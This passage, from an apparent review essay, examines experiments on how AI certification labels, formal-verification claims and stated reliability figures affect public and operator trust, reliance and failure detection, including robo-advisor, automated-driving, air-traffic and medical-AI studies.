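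Critics have focused on the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs give strong guarantees about systems of symbols but not about the physical world, and that the threats people fear most from AI are too complex to model adequately. For example, nobody has a model of the human body good enough to prove that a new molecule is harmless.

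Such proofs can still be useful despite the objection. An operator who was 99% confident in the world model would have cut the risk from one in 100 to one in 10,000. But the objection casts doubt on the 99%, and there is no agreed method for estimating that figure for a model of the world at large. The objection is much weaker against narrower aims, such as proving that the software confining an AI system has no memory errors. A program is already a system of symbols, so a model of it can be very close to the real thing, and engineers have done comparable work for seL4.

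## Experiments with seals, certificates and proofs shown to the public

Since 2023, several research teams have measured how much members of the public trust an AI system after seeing the seals and short statements that products carry as guarantees.

The first two studies differed on whether certification raises trust in AI. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed another 302, who were representative of the Swiss population. Labels showing that an AI system had passed an audit raised people's trust in it and their willingness to use it, in both low-stakes and high-stakes scenarios. The labels were less effective at settling worries about how well a system performs. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found in a preregistered online study that seals generally made no difference to trust. When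 asked what they expected from a seal for AI, participants most wanted verification, although they understood verification seals less well than any other kind.

So the public seems to want proofs without quite knowing what they are. Magdalena Wischnewski, one of these researchers, then worked with another team to test what happens when a product comes with a proof.

### A robo-advisor with a proof

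A robo-advisor is a program that asks customers about their finances and preferences and chooses investments for them. For *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) recruited 520 people in Germany through the online panel Prolific. Each participant imagined inheriting 100,000 euros and turning to an online bank, FinAid, for help investing it.

The participants fell into four groups. The first read only that their adviser was FinBot, an AI that the bank had used since 2022. The second also read that the TÜV, a German inspection body best known for checking cars, had certified FinBot. For the third, FinBot came with a mathematical proof instead of a certificate. The fourth had a human adviser, Holger Müller, with recognised training and an outside audit.

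All participants then completed a mock interview about their experience and preferences, saw a portfolio, and typed in how much of the inheritance the adviser should invest. Any money they held back would stay in an account that lost value to inflation and charges. Afterward, they filled in questionnaires. Tausch and colleagues expected trust and investment to be lowest with the plain FinBot, higher with the certified one, and highest with the verified one.

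| | Plain FinBot | Certified FinBot | Verified FinBot | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Perceived dependability (1 to 7) | 4.43 | 4.45 | 4.41 | 4.72 |
| Clarity of mental model (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Mean investment (euros) | 51,673 | 54,454 | 56,020 | 59,696 |
| Median investment (euros) | 50,000 | 50,000 | 65,000 | 62,500 |

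Trust did not rise. The three FinBot ratings even run slightly the wrong way, though the differences are well within what chance would produce.

The study was large enough for its null result to be fairly informative. Given the group sizes and the spread of the answers, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on trust runs from about −0.34 to +0.10 points for the proof and from about −0.31 to +0.11 for the certificate. Either could still raise trust slightly, but an increase of a quarter of a point would be hard to reconcile with these data.

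The only rating that differed was the clarity of participants' mental models, meaning their picture of how the system works, what it is for and where its limits lie. The verified FinBot scored 0.35 points higher than the plain one, a statistically significant difference of roughly half a standard deviation. The certified version scored in between and did not differ reliably from either.

Tausch and colleagues see this as a benefit, because users with a good mental model know what to expect of a system. But the scale measures whether people think they have an idea of how the system works, not whether that idea is right. The text about the proof did not explain how FinBot chooses investments. The group with the plain FinBot also had one less paragraph to read, so the extra clarity may have come from reading more text about the adviser, whatever its content. The word "proven" may also give people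 an unearned feeling of understanding. That would be a problem for calibration, because people who feel sure of a system's limits have less reason to look for them.

### Whether the proof changed how much people invested

The paper's subtitle is "Irrelevant for subjective end-user trust, yet decisive for investment behavior?" The case for "decisive" rests on the medians. The median amount handed over was 65,000 euros in the verified group, compared with 50,000 in the other two FinBot groups, and the most common amount was 80,000 euros instead of 50,000.

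Neither of the study's two statistical tests gives good evidence that the guarantees affected investments. A comparison of the mean investments gave a p-value of 0.54, and a comparison of ranks, which suits such unevenly spread answers better, gave 0.42. If the guarantees had no effect, differences at least this large would appear in about half of such experiments.

Medians are also unreliable here because people answered in round numbers. Answers cluster at 50,000 and 80,000 euros with few in between, so in a group of 133, a few different answers can shift the median by thousands. The means are steadier, and they differ by only about 4,300 euros, with a confidence interval from roughly −3,000 to +12,000. Reliably detecting a true difference of 4,300 euros would take about 800 people per group, roughly six times as many as took part.

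The extremes don't show a clear pattern either. Slightly more of the verified group than of the plain group invested everything (12.8% against 9.3%), but slightly more also invested nothing (7.5% against 5.4%). The second difference is about three people in a group of this size.

Tausch and colleagues acknowledge that the difference is not significant, but suggest that a proof might change behaviour without changing trust because people may act on seals without noticing them. That could be true of some seals, but the study has not established the effect it would explain. The results so far are too weak to justify the word "decisive", even with a question mark. A modest effect on investment is still possible, and the team's planned follow-up would test it better, with incentives that simulate real stakes and a tidier way of recording the sum.

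The sums are also closer to a stated intention than to reliance, because participants typed in what they would do with hypothetical money. Trust ratings did, however, explain about a quarter of the variation in the sums.

### What participants read about the proof

The paper gives an example of what verification could prove about a robo-advisor. Writing f(x) for the portfolio that the program recommends to customer x, the main part is:

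for every possible x, if x is risk-averse, then f(x) is low-risk.

In addition, only customers who say they are comfortable with risk may get a riskier portfolio. This property is sensible to verify, but narrow. A program would satisfy it even if it put everybody's money into the same savings bond or chose low-risk funds with very high fees.

Participants read a claim much broader than the proof. The introduction to the verified FinBot stated that its "correct functioning has been formally proven" and that the AI therefore reliably delivers the results it is supposed to deliver. A mock web page below gave further information on the evidence. Anyone who took the introduction at face value, even after reading it carefully, would have overestimated what was proven, because the bank's wording overstated the proof's scope.

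The introduction also told participants in the verified condition that the proof did not ensure standards and appropriate processes in FinBot's work, and those in the certified condition that the certificate did not ensure that FinBot functioned correctly. These disclaimers are honest and more than most advertisements offer, but a reader who learns that a certificate does not ensure correct functioning has a good reason not to trust the product more. The study therefore can't show how people respond to a seal without a disclaimer. Neither disclaimer mentioned that the guarantee did not cover returns, the limit an investor would care about most.

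The risk-matching property gives a cautious investor some reason to hand over more of the inheritance, since the program will not take big risks with it, but gives an investor who is happy with risk hardly any. If so, flat trust ratings are close to what a public that understood the proof would have produced. It is just as possible that participants believed the broad claim but gave it little weight, or never took it in. The control question, about who had put together and managed the portfolio, tested whether participants remembered their adviser, not whether they noticed the proof. The difference in mental-model ratings suggests that at least some of them noticed something.

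The portfolio may have added to the confusion. In every condition it mixed government bonds, property funds and shares with cryptocurrencies, and its description seems to have been the same whatever preferences a participant had given in the interview. If so, a program that came with a proof that it matched investments to risk preferences would have recommended cryptocurrencies even to participants who had just asked for safety. Participants who thought the portfolio riskier trusted their adviser less (a correlation of −0.48), though this would probably be true with or without a proof.

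The most basic limitation is that the experiment could not measure calibration. FinBot was the same fictional product in all three conditions, with no error rate and no track record of good or bad advice, so no rating of it could be too high or too low. The other experiments that ask for opinions of an imaginary product have the same limitation.

### One good or bad result outweighed the guarantee

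At the end of the session, half the participants read that the adviser's investment had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half read that it had lost 3% a year. An investment of 50,000 euros would have grown to about 80,500 euros in the first case and shrunk to about 42,900 in the second.

Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after a gain than after a loss, so the average person in the successful group trusted the adviser more than about 89% of the unsuccessful group did. Ratings of dependability differed even more, at 4.91 out of 7 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss. By comparison, the proof had lowered trust by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

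Tausch and colleagues find this troubling, because the text attributed the result to the market as well as the adviser's strategy. They argue that certification and formal verification are better evidence of an adviser's overall quality than the result of one investment. They are right that people often read too much into a single outcome. But a proof that recommendations match a customer's appetite for risk gives no evidence about whether the recommended funds make money, while five years of returns give at least a little. Participants also had no benchmark. A loss of 3% a year is respectable if comparable funds lost 8%, and poor if they gained 6%. Tausch and colleagues suggest showing customers how other investments did over the same period, which would help customers far more than a proof would in judging how much to blame the adviser.

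The study also tested whether a guarantee makes failure more damaging, as expectancy violation theory predicts, and found little sign that it does. Loss of trust after a failed investment varied somewhat between the four advisers, but follow-up comparisons found no clear difference between any two of them. If any adviser lost more trust than the rest, it was probably the human. Mistrust and dependability did not vary in this way. This was a weak test, though, because the guarantee had not raised expectations in the first place, so failure was unlikely to disappoint.

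### A certified system that makes mistakes

Wischnewski, Scharmann, Ridder and Krämer tested whether certificates help or hurt judgement when people use an AI system that is sometimes wrong. They presented the experiment in April 2026 at CHI, a leading conference on how people interact with computers. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI, gives the main figures. The 644 participants worked with a system that identified bacterial infestation, and the researchers varied whether it had a certificate and how reliable it was.

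Before using the system, participants rated their trust in it at 3.53 with the certificate and 3.19 without it. If these ratings varied as much as those for FinBot, the difference is about 0.4 standard deviations, which is larger than any effect consistent with the robo-advisor data. Vigilance, the intention to monitor the system, was a little lower with the certificate, at 3.67 compared with 3.87.

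The drop in vigilance is small, and it was measured by what participants said about checking the system, not by how much they checked it. But they answered before they had seen the system do anything, so the certificate alone had made them slightly less watchful, and it did so equally for the unreliable and reliable versions.

After people had used the system, the certificate no longer had any direct effect on their trust or vigilance, which depended instead on how reliable the system had been. This is somewhat reassuring, since people updated on better evidence when they had it. Whether this would happen outside the laboratory depends on how often a system fails. Participants in an experiment can discover that an aid is unreliable within one session, but most users of a program like the dose calculator would go a long time without seeing an error.

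When the system performed badly, participants did report a larger gap between what they had expected and what they got if the system was certified. Those who reported a larger gap trusted the system less. RC Trust (2026), the German research centre where part of the team works, says the lesson is that certification raises expectations beyond what it can guarantee.

This pattern fits expectancy violation theory better than the FinBot result does, perhaps because this certificate had raised expectations. The evidence is weaker for the second step than for the first, because researchers can control who sees a certificate but not who feels let down. Someone who has come to distrust a system for other reasons may report afterwards that it fell short of expectations, in which case the distrust would explain the disappointment. The total effect of the certificate on trust after use was also close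 to zero. Certified systems that failed did not clearly end up less trusted than uncertified ones that failed, so the extra disappointment was either small or offset by some remaining goodwill.

Unlike the other studies, OwnYourAI measured reliance. It reports that a certificate raised relative AI reliance, especially when the system was unreliable. This means that participants whose first answer was wrong were more likely to switch when the system was right. A plausible explanation is that people who notice an aid's mistakes start to dismiss its good advice along with the bad, and that a certificate keeps them considering its advice.

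OwnYourAI presents this as more appropriate reliance, but the summary does not report the other half of the measure, relative self-reliance, which could reverse that conclusion. As in the radiographer's case, a label that makes people follow a poor aid more often, whether or not the aid is right, can raise relative AI reliance yet reduce how many answers they get right.

### What the label is compared with

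Three further experiments found that labels do raise trust. De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, tested labels certifying "Trustworthy AI", a set of principles from a European Commission expert group that includes fairness, prevention of harm and respect for human control. A simple label increased both cognitive trust, which is a judgement of a system's competence and reliability, and affective trust, which is more like an emotional bond. It also increased people's intention to use the system, mostly by raising cognitive trust. A label that spelled out the principles had a stronger effect than one that did not.

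The first of the three experiments had a small, unusual sample. De Almeida and colleagues recruited people through social media and direct messages, then excluded 38 who had agreed with the statement "I have never used a smartphone". About nine in ten of the remaining 128 had a university degree. But the effect of the label appeared again in both later experiments.

The third experiment added a second AI system that had no label. People who had seen a labelled system put less cognitive trust in the unlabelled one and were less inclined to use it, even though the unlabelled system itself had not changed.

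This spillover is one reason why experiments on labels are hard to compare. Suppose two systems would each score 3.2 for trust if people saw them separately. Side by side, the one with a label might score 3.4 and the one without 3.0. Half of that 0.4 gap comes from people marking down the unlabelled system. Each participant in the robo-advisor study saw only one adviser, so nobody could compare the plain FinBot with a certified one. That design removes the contrast and possibly much of the effect. But it can't fully explain why the studies' results differ, because the first experiment in *Beyond Black Boxes* also showed a label to some people and not others, and still found a difference.

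Whether people should trust a system less because another one has a label depends on how common the label is. Suppose 80% of the products in a market are good. If the scheme is well established, and 90% of the good products and 10% of the bad ones carry the label, only about 31% of the unlabelled products are good, so people should be wary of them. If the scheme is new, and only 10% of the good products and 1% of the bad ones carry the label, about 78% of the unlabelled products are good, almost the same as in the whole market. Certification of consumer AI is still closer to the second case, but participants who marked down the unlabelled system may have been reacting as if it were the first.

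In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) similarly notes that because certification is usually voluntary, a product without a certificate could have failed the assessment or never been assessed. Pfeuffer therefore replaced the certificate, which a product either has or lacks, with a graded label modelled on the traffic-light scores that some European countries put on food. One hundred people rated fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, some without a label and some with a label for low, intermediate or high trustworthiness.

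Higher grades increased people's trust in the product, their intention to use it and their estimate of its worth, but didn't improve their opinion of the brand. Products without a label scored about the same as products with the intermediate grade. An earlier experiment by Pfeuffer on data security and privacy labels found the same.

People apparently assume that an unassessed product is of middling quality. That assumption would do no harm under the new scheme in the example, but it would be far too generous under the established one. A graded label can at least lower trust as well as raise it, whereas a seal of approval can lower trust only by being absent. Experiments with invented fridges cannot show whether a graded label brings trust to the right level.

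### Who stands behind the label

In the 2024 seal study, trust in the system rose only among people who trusted the institution that had issued the seal. This fits signalling theory, in which a certificate is only as credible as its issuer. It would also explain why the same kind of label works in some countries or samples but not in others.

There is some doubt about cause and effect, however, because researchers cannot randomly assign people to trust an institution. People who trust official bodies may be more trusting in general, and might have rated the AI higher even without a seal. A cleaner test would show everyone the same certificate and vary only the name of the issuer, for instance an inspection body, the developer or an unknown organisation.

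The robo-advisor study unintentionally comes close to such a comparison. The certified FinBot carried the name of the TÜV, which German participants know well, although the TÜV's AI laboratory was not yet certifying AI systems when the study ran. The introduction to the verified FinBot named no outside body. It said that the company had developed the AI, that the AI had been verified mathematically and that a computer had checked the results. The study therefore compared a well-known certifier with an unnamed verifier as well as a certificate with a proof. If the issuer matters as much as the 2024 result suggests, the proof started at a disadvantage, and participants could prefer proofs despite the equal trust ratings.

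A bank customer has to take somebody's word that a proof exists and that it applies to the program now running, although in theory a proof should need no issuer to vouch for it, since anyone with the right software can check it. Without a trusted institution, the public has only the seller's claim.

Gaballah, Cetinkaya, Wischnewski and Sasse interviewed 15 AI experts and 15 lay users about AI certification. According to OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, both groups preferred independent certifiers, and the lay users viewed certification more favourably than the experts did. Lay users favoured yearly re-checks, as with a car, while experts wanted monitoring tied to system updates. The experts have the better argument, because software can change completely the day after an annual inspection. Lay users who think a certificate is good for a year will probably keep trusting it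 after an update has made it obsolete.

### Stakes and the choice of outcome

The lack of real stakes, which Tausch and colleagues offer as one reason for their null result, doesn't explain why the studies disagree. The concern is reasonable, because trust matters only when something is at risk. But the news of a gain or loss was also imaginary, and it changed trust a great deal. The other label experiments also asked about hypothetical products, and they found effects.

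The stakes in the imagined situation also seem to matter less than one might expect. People in the Swiss study wanted labels more, and responded to them more, when the stakes were high, but in *Beyond Black Boxes* the effects appeared at both levels of stakes. An imagined inheritance of 100,000 euros surely counts as high stakes, so if anything the guarantees should have done well in that scenario.

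People's statements about what matters to them are a poor guide to what influences them. Tausch and colleagues cite a survey by Todd and Seay (2020) in which about 71% of investors who had used a robo-advisor called certifications very important in choosing a financial adviser, but certification made no measurable difference in their experiment.

The choice of outcome probably explains more of the difference in results. Tausch and colleagues used a trust questionnaire with separate questions about aspects such as integrity, ability and transparency, but they analysed only the items on overall trust. A certificate about orderly processes might raise confidence in a bank's integrity without changing confidence in its stock-picking, and that effect could disappear in a measure of overall trust. De Almeida and colleagues asked about competence and reliability separately, and the label mainly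 affected those ratings.

It is also easier to shift an intention than an action. Most of the positive results concern how much people say they trust a product, whether they would use it or what they think it is worth. These answers may well predict whether somebody downloads an app, but they are less informative about whether that person later checks a wrong answer from the app or moves on. Of the experiments with the public described here, only the one on bacterial infestation gave people that choice.

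## Experiments with operators told how good an automated aid is

Few experiments have given trained operators a certificate or a proof and then recorded how they used the system. The nearest evidence comes from laboratory studies in which researchers tell people how good an automated aid is before a detection, monitoring or driving task. The researchers may describe who built the aid and how it did in testing, give a percentage, or introduce the aid in a way that makes it sound more or less dependable. Most participants are students, but the aid actually fails during the task, unlike in experiments with imaginary products, so the researchers can see whether people catch the failure.

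### Describing an aid as expert or unproven

Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007) varied an adviser's "pedigree" by describing the adviser as an expert or a novice. Participants searched 200 X-ray images of luggage for contraband with advice from a person or a machine. Under either description, the adviser was right 70% of the time for some groups and 90% for others. Spain (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*, reports that participants trusted experts more. When the machine was right only 70% of the time, they also followed the "expert" more at first, but this difference shrank as they saw errors, and by the end they followed the "novice" more. They also judged the expert machine to be less reliable, although both machines made the same number of mistakes.

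Expectancy violation theory predicts this effect, which is clearer here than in the experiments with consumers. It may be stronger for machines than for people, since Madhavan (2005), in *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization*, found that errors reduced people's use of "expert" automation significantly more than their use of "expert" humans. But an aid that is right 70% of the time makes about 60 mistakes in 200 images, far more than anyone would expect of a certified product.

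Spain's own experiment used a description closer to a certificate. Students looked for enemy soldiers and vehicles in simulated radar images, each shown for one second. On most trials the aid then indicated that a target could be present, with 25%, 50% or 75% confidence. One group read that recent testing showed the aid "set the standard" for military target detection and that the US Department of Defense was using it. The other group read that it did not meet the standard. Both groups used the same aid, with accurate confidence figures. Of the 115 students, 80 worked with the aid and remained in the analysis.

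| | Aid said to set the standard | Aid said to fall short of it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before use | 4.82 | 3.64 |
| Trust after each session | 3.31 | 2.84 |
| Trust in individual diagnoses (1 to 5) | 2.92 | 2.50 |
| Reported a target when the aid suggested one | 58% | 52% |
| Reported a target when there was none | 51% | 45% |

The gap in trust narrowed from 1.18 points to 0.47 but did not close, even though participants learned after each of the 192 images whether they had been right. Spain had expected trust in the praised aid to fall faster as errors accumulated, but the statistical tests did not support this. The order did not reverse as it had in the luggage task, possibly because the aid gave confidence figures, and an aid that gives a 25% chance of a target when there is none has not obviously made a mistake.

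The favourable test report made people more willing to report a target, but there is no sign that it made them better at finding one. They raised about six more false alarms per 100 target-free images than the other group, and the two groups' overall scores did not differ reliably.

Describing an aid to operators can increase their reliance on it, even when the description warns that the aid is unproven. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Madhavan had 40 students look for knives in 400 luggage images. Half learned only that they would have an automated aid. The other half read about its development and functions, and were warned that it was new and that its credibility was not yet established. The informed group trusted it more (6.90 against 5.59). When the aid was right 70% of the time, they also accepted its all-clears more often (74% against 63%). When it was right 90% of the time, the description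 did not affect how often students accepted its all-clears.

Madhavan concludes that background information led to more appropriate use of the aid, which is probably true for all-clears. Only a fifth of the bags contained a knife, so if the aid's errors were spread evenly, the 70% aid's all-clears were right about 90% of the time and its alarms only about 37%. The informed group also followed alarms slightly more often (62% against 55%), but this difference was not significant by the paper's own threshold (p = 0.07). The description may just have made people more inclined to agree with the aid. Like the extra paragraph about FinBot's proof, the description told people more about the system but not when it would be wrong.

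The effect of a description can also wear off completely. In Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009), *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, younger and older adults used an automated aid to receive packages and dispatch trucks in a simulated warehouse. Subtle differences in how the researchers described the aid changed how much participants depended on it. This effect persisted through some failures but disappeared with further experience. By then participants were guided by the kinds of error they had seen when the aid raised an alarm.

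### Stating how often an aid is right

A percentage is easier to check against experience than a word like "expert". Barg-Walkow and Rogers tested what happens when people are told the wrong percentage in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*. Participants did two tasks at once with an aid that was right 75% of the time. The researchers told some participants that the aid was right 90% of the time, others 75% and others 60%, then followed them over two days in one experiment and four days in another.

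At the start, everyone believed the figure they were told. After the first day, the estimates of those told 90% no longer differed measurably from the true figure. Those told 60% kept underestimating the aid until the end of both experiments. Yet the groups differed little in how they used the aid.

The effect of the exaggerated figure did not last, which is encouraging for guarantees. The effect of the low figure did last, which is harder to explain, since both figures were wrong by 15 points. Perhaps people who expect a poor aid notice its errors and take them as confirmation. A developer who overstates a system's limits could then leave users with a lasting poor opinion of it, although in this experiment that opinion hardly affected what they did.

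Marusich (2016) found that pairs of participants in a simulated command-and-control task performed worse when they were given incorrect information about how reliable a source was.

Accurate reliability figures can help operators use an aid well. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied aids that tell soldiers whether a possible target is a friend. Such an aid recognises friends by their transponders, so when it returns "unknown" the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed. The researchers had 24 people use aids of differing reliability in a simulation and told half of them how reliable each aid was. Those who were told adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately. In a study by Walliser and colleagues (2016), participants supervised four drones that identified targets automatically, and those who knew how often the identifications were correct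 used a better strategy and performed better.

A stated reliability figure may influence some people more than others. In *Two Routes to Trust Calibration*, Kraus, Forster and colleagues introduced 519 people to an automated driving system, varying its stated reliability and its brand's reputation. Both affected trust, but people who enjoy effortful thinking gave more weight to the reliability information. This fits the elaboration likelihood model, in which only motivated readers weigh the content of a claim.

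Of these experiments, McGuirl and Sarter's (2006) was the closest to real operations. Pilots flew 28 simulated flights in icing conditions with a system that diagnosed the effects of ice on the aircraft. One group was given a fixed accuracy figure of 70%. The other saw the system's confidence change between 89%, 50% and 25% as conditions changed. Pilots who saw the changing figure judged the system's accuracy better, made better decisions and stalled less often. Those given the fixed figure tended to follow the system's advice too much.

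A certificate is more like the fixed figure, because it stays the same for the whole flight even if the system works much better in some conditions than in others. The result suggests that a pilot would benefit more from a display showing when a proof's assumptions no longer hold than from knowing that the proof exists.

But people don't necessarily make the best use of an accurate figure. In Spain's experiment, when the aid was 25%, 50% and 75% confident that a target was present, participants reported one on 36%, 54% and 75% of images. Spain treats matching the aid's percentages as ideal, but on the poorer images participants' own judgement was close to guesswork. Someone who can see nothing useful in an image should always answer yes when the aid is 75% confident and always no when it is 25% confident. Doing so is right on 75% of those trials, whereas matching the percentages is right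 on only 62.5%.

### Explaining why an aid errs

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, tested whether an explanation could preserve trust in an automated aid that makes mistakes. In three studies, students looked at slides of terrain and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present. At first they considered their aid trustworthy. After seeing it err, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why errors might occur.

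The explanation increased trust and reliance even when the aid's performance did not warrant them. This helped people who would otherwise have rejected a good aid, but it also led some to rely on a bad aid that they would rightly have rejected. A guarantee could cause a similar problem. After a failure, a developer can often say truthfully that the fault lay outside the scope of the proof. Users may then excuse the failure, although the system will keep failing in that way just as often.

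### The first failure

When an aid errs every few minutes, operators soon correct a false impression of its quality. A false impression could be most dangerous when a driver or an air traffic controller has to deal with a single failure after hours of flawless operation, as may happen in their work.

Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) came closest to testing this in a car. Forty people took a 17-minute motorway drive in a simulated vehicle that drove itself but sometimes needed the driver to take over. Before the drive, one group received information meant to raise their trust and the other information meant to lower it. The automation was the same for both groups. The drive included three traffic situations, and participants had another task to do between them. In the second situation, they had to take over to avoid hitting an obstacle.

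The group with raised trust spent less time looking at the road and the instruments. On average, they took control 1.15 seconds later than the other group, and a car travelling at 120 kilometres an hour covers about 38 metres in that time. Six of them hit the obstacle, while nobody in the other group did. If the groups were equal in size, chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about 2% of the time.

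This is the strongest evidence that a favourable introduction can cause people to miss a failure, but it comes from six crashes in a simulator. No group received a neutral introduction, so the promotional information may have made drivers careless, or the discouraging information may have made drivers unusually alert. According to the paper's abstract, when taking over was optional, the odds of overruling the car were 3.65 to 5 times higher in the group with raised trust, which is hard to reconcile with that group watching the road less.

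*Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023) separated the effects of expectation and experience more cleanly. In a simulation of air traffic control, an automated system detected and resolved every conflict between aircraft except one. Participants had no earlier failures from which to learn how reliable the system was, only the researchers' instructions. They were better at catching the missed conflict when the instructions had led them to expect low rather than high reliability at that point. Their trust in the system also rose the longer they worked before the failure.

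So a claim of high reliability can make the first failure harder to catch, and a long run without errors may make it harder still. In a separate flight simulation with a single automation failure, more participants detected the failure when it came in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than when it came in the last ten.

*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) examined simulated air traffic control with two forms of automation, one of which did less of the controller's work than the other. The simpler aid could help people when the more advanced one failed, provided that it stayed reliable, but could do harm if it failed too. This suggests a possible use for proofs, since engineers might be able to prove a simple conflict alert correct even if they could not prove anything comparable about the system that chooses the aircraft's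 new course. The alert would then give the controller some protection against the complex system's mistakes, as long as both did not depend on the same faulty radar data.

### How long a false claim can last

Across these experiments, people mostly revise their belief in an exaggerated claim about an aid once they see enough evidence, as participants did with the certified system for identifying bacteria. How soon they do so depends heavily on how often the aid fails.

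Suppose someone is told that an aid is right 90% of the time when the true figure is 75%, as in Barg-Walkow and Rogers's experiment. A perfect reasoner who considered only these two figures, and started out 95% confident in the 90% figure, would need about 64 trials on average to become 95% confident that it was false. Each failure would multiply the odds in favour of 75% by 2.5 (0.25/0.10), and each success would multiply them by about 0.83 (0.75/0.90).

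If the claimed failure rate is one in 10,000 and the true rate is 2.5 in 10,000, the claim is wrong by the same factor, but the reasoner needs about 74,000 trials to notice. A nurse who used such an aid 10,000 times a year would take more than seven years to find out. These are averages, and some people would learn sooner because they happened to see two or three early failures.

The calculation also assumes that the nurse finds out about every error. In the luggage and target-detection tasks, the computer showed participants after each trial whether they had been right. At a real airport, a screener who misses a knife doesn't notice and counts the bag as another success. When failures are rare, operators are therefore unlikely to learn from their own experience that a guarantee is false, and would have to rely on records from many users.

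Training can expose operators to failures sooner by making failures more common. Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006) used an aid that diagnosed and managed faults in a system. Some participants encountered wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that the aid might fail. Those who had experienced failures were later less complacent and did more to cross-check the aid's diagnoses. A simulator could give operators of a partly verified system similar experience by staging failures that the proof doesn't cover.

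Operators can also be too sceptical. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) reports two experiments on automated weather forecasts, with 208 and 163 participants. People trusted and depended on the automation more when it was more reliable, but still underused it when it was highly reliable. A credible guarantee could help, because people would learn in advance what they would otherwise learn only from thousands of forecasts.

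### From a percentage to a proof about one property

One reason not to apply these findings directly to formal verification is that a reliability figure counts every kind of failure, whereas a proof covers only some. An operator told that a system is 90% reliable can check the figure by counting errors. If the operator is told instead that a car's braking rule is proved correct, only errors in that rule count against the claim, and the operator may be unable to tell from the driver's seat whether the rule or the camera caused a late stop. Experience might therefore be slower to correct an operator who reads too much into a proof than one who was given a wrong percentage, even when the system fails just as often.

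People told that an aid is 90% reliable also know to expect one failure in ten, whereas a proof leads them to expect no failures of a certain kind and gives no rate for the rest. The people in Barg-Walkow and Rogers's experiment who heard the highest figure still had reason to watch for mistakes. Someone who thinks "verified" means the system cannot fail has no such reason, so the laboratory results could understate the danger at the first failure. They could also overstate it, because many operators will dismiss "verified" as sales talk, as investors may have done with FinBot. None of the experiments with operators can show which is more likely.

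A partial proof calls for selective checking, as when a nurse stops recalculating doses but still compares weights. An experiment that reports only how often people followed the aid would not show whether they checked selectively.

*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* is more relevant here because it concerns information about particular kinds of error. Participants searched for underwater mines with an automated recognition system that gave more false alarms in some conditions than in others. The researchers told one group, but not the other, about the change in false alarms and misses. Informed participants trusted the system more and were more consistent in how readily they reported a mine. This suggests that people can make some use of information about one type of error, at least when the information is simple and the errors are frequent enough to notice.

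To properly test how a proof affects reliance, researchers could give operators a system that can fail in two ways and truthfully guarantee that one of those failures will not occur. They would measure how often operators catch the other kind, compared with operators who have the same system but no guarantee. If the guarantee leads operators to miss more of these failures, they have taken it to cover more than it does.

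Each operator can face a first failure only once, so an experiment needs many operators. If 20% of operators miss the failure without a guarantee and 30% miss it with one, the experiment needs about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 working airport screeners, but varied how reliable the screeners' explosives detection aid was. Finding nearly 600 pilots or controllers for a single simulated failure would be much harder, which may be one reason experiments with trained operators are scarce.

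## Regulatory approval and the trust of patients and clinicians

Regulatory approval of medical products is a guarantee that many people already know. Carmona Clavijo, Nong and colleagues (2026), in *Public Expectations for Food and Drug Administration Approval*, found that 67% of 982 American adults considered FDA approval of an AI eye-screening tool fairly or very important. But the robo-advisor research suggests that people who call certification important do not always act on it, so experiments that make people choose are more informative.

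### How much approval adds to a patient's choice

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 American adults to imagine having a rash and visiting a medical facility where a booth photographs the rash and an AI model makes an initial diagnosis. Each person saw six pairs of visits, which differed at random in six features. They chose one visit from each pair and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis, for a total of 36,000 rated visits.

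The main result for each feature is its average marginal component effect. For FDA approval, this is essentially how often people chose a visit when its AI was approved, minus how often they chose one when its AI was unapproved. The other features varied at random, so they were about equally common in both sets of visits and their effects cancel out.

| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in probability of choosing it (percentage points) |
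|---|---|---|
| FDA approval | No approval | 11.1 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No certification | 11.1 |
| Local hospital certification | No certification | 7.8 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | 11.9 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | Worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| AI as good as a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
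| AI better than a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |

The effect of 11.1 points understates how much approval mattered when the two AIs differed in it, because in about half of the pairs both had the same approval status and approval could not influence the choice. If the features of the two visits varied independently, people chose the approved AI about 61% of the time when only one of the two had approval. By the same calculation, they chose the visit with a clinician about 68% of the time when the other had none.

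Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance mattered most, with better-than-specialist performance counting nearly three times as much as FDA approval. That ratio depends on the baseline, because it compares the widest possible gap in performance with having or lacking approval. Improving from general practitioner to specialist level added 5.7 points, about half as much as approval. If the effects are additive, the average respondent would prefer an approved AI that performs like a general practitioner to an unapproved one that performs like a specialist.

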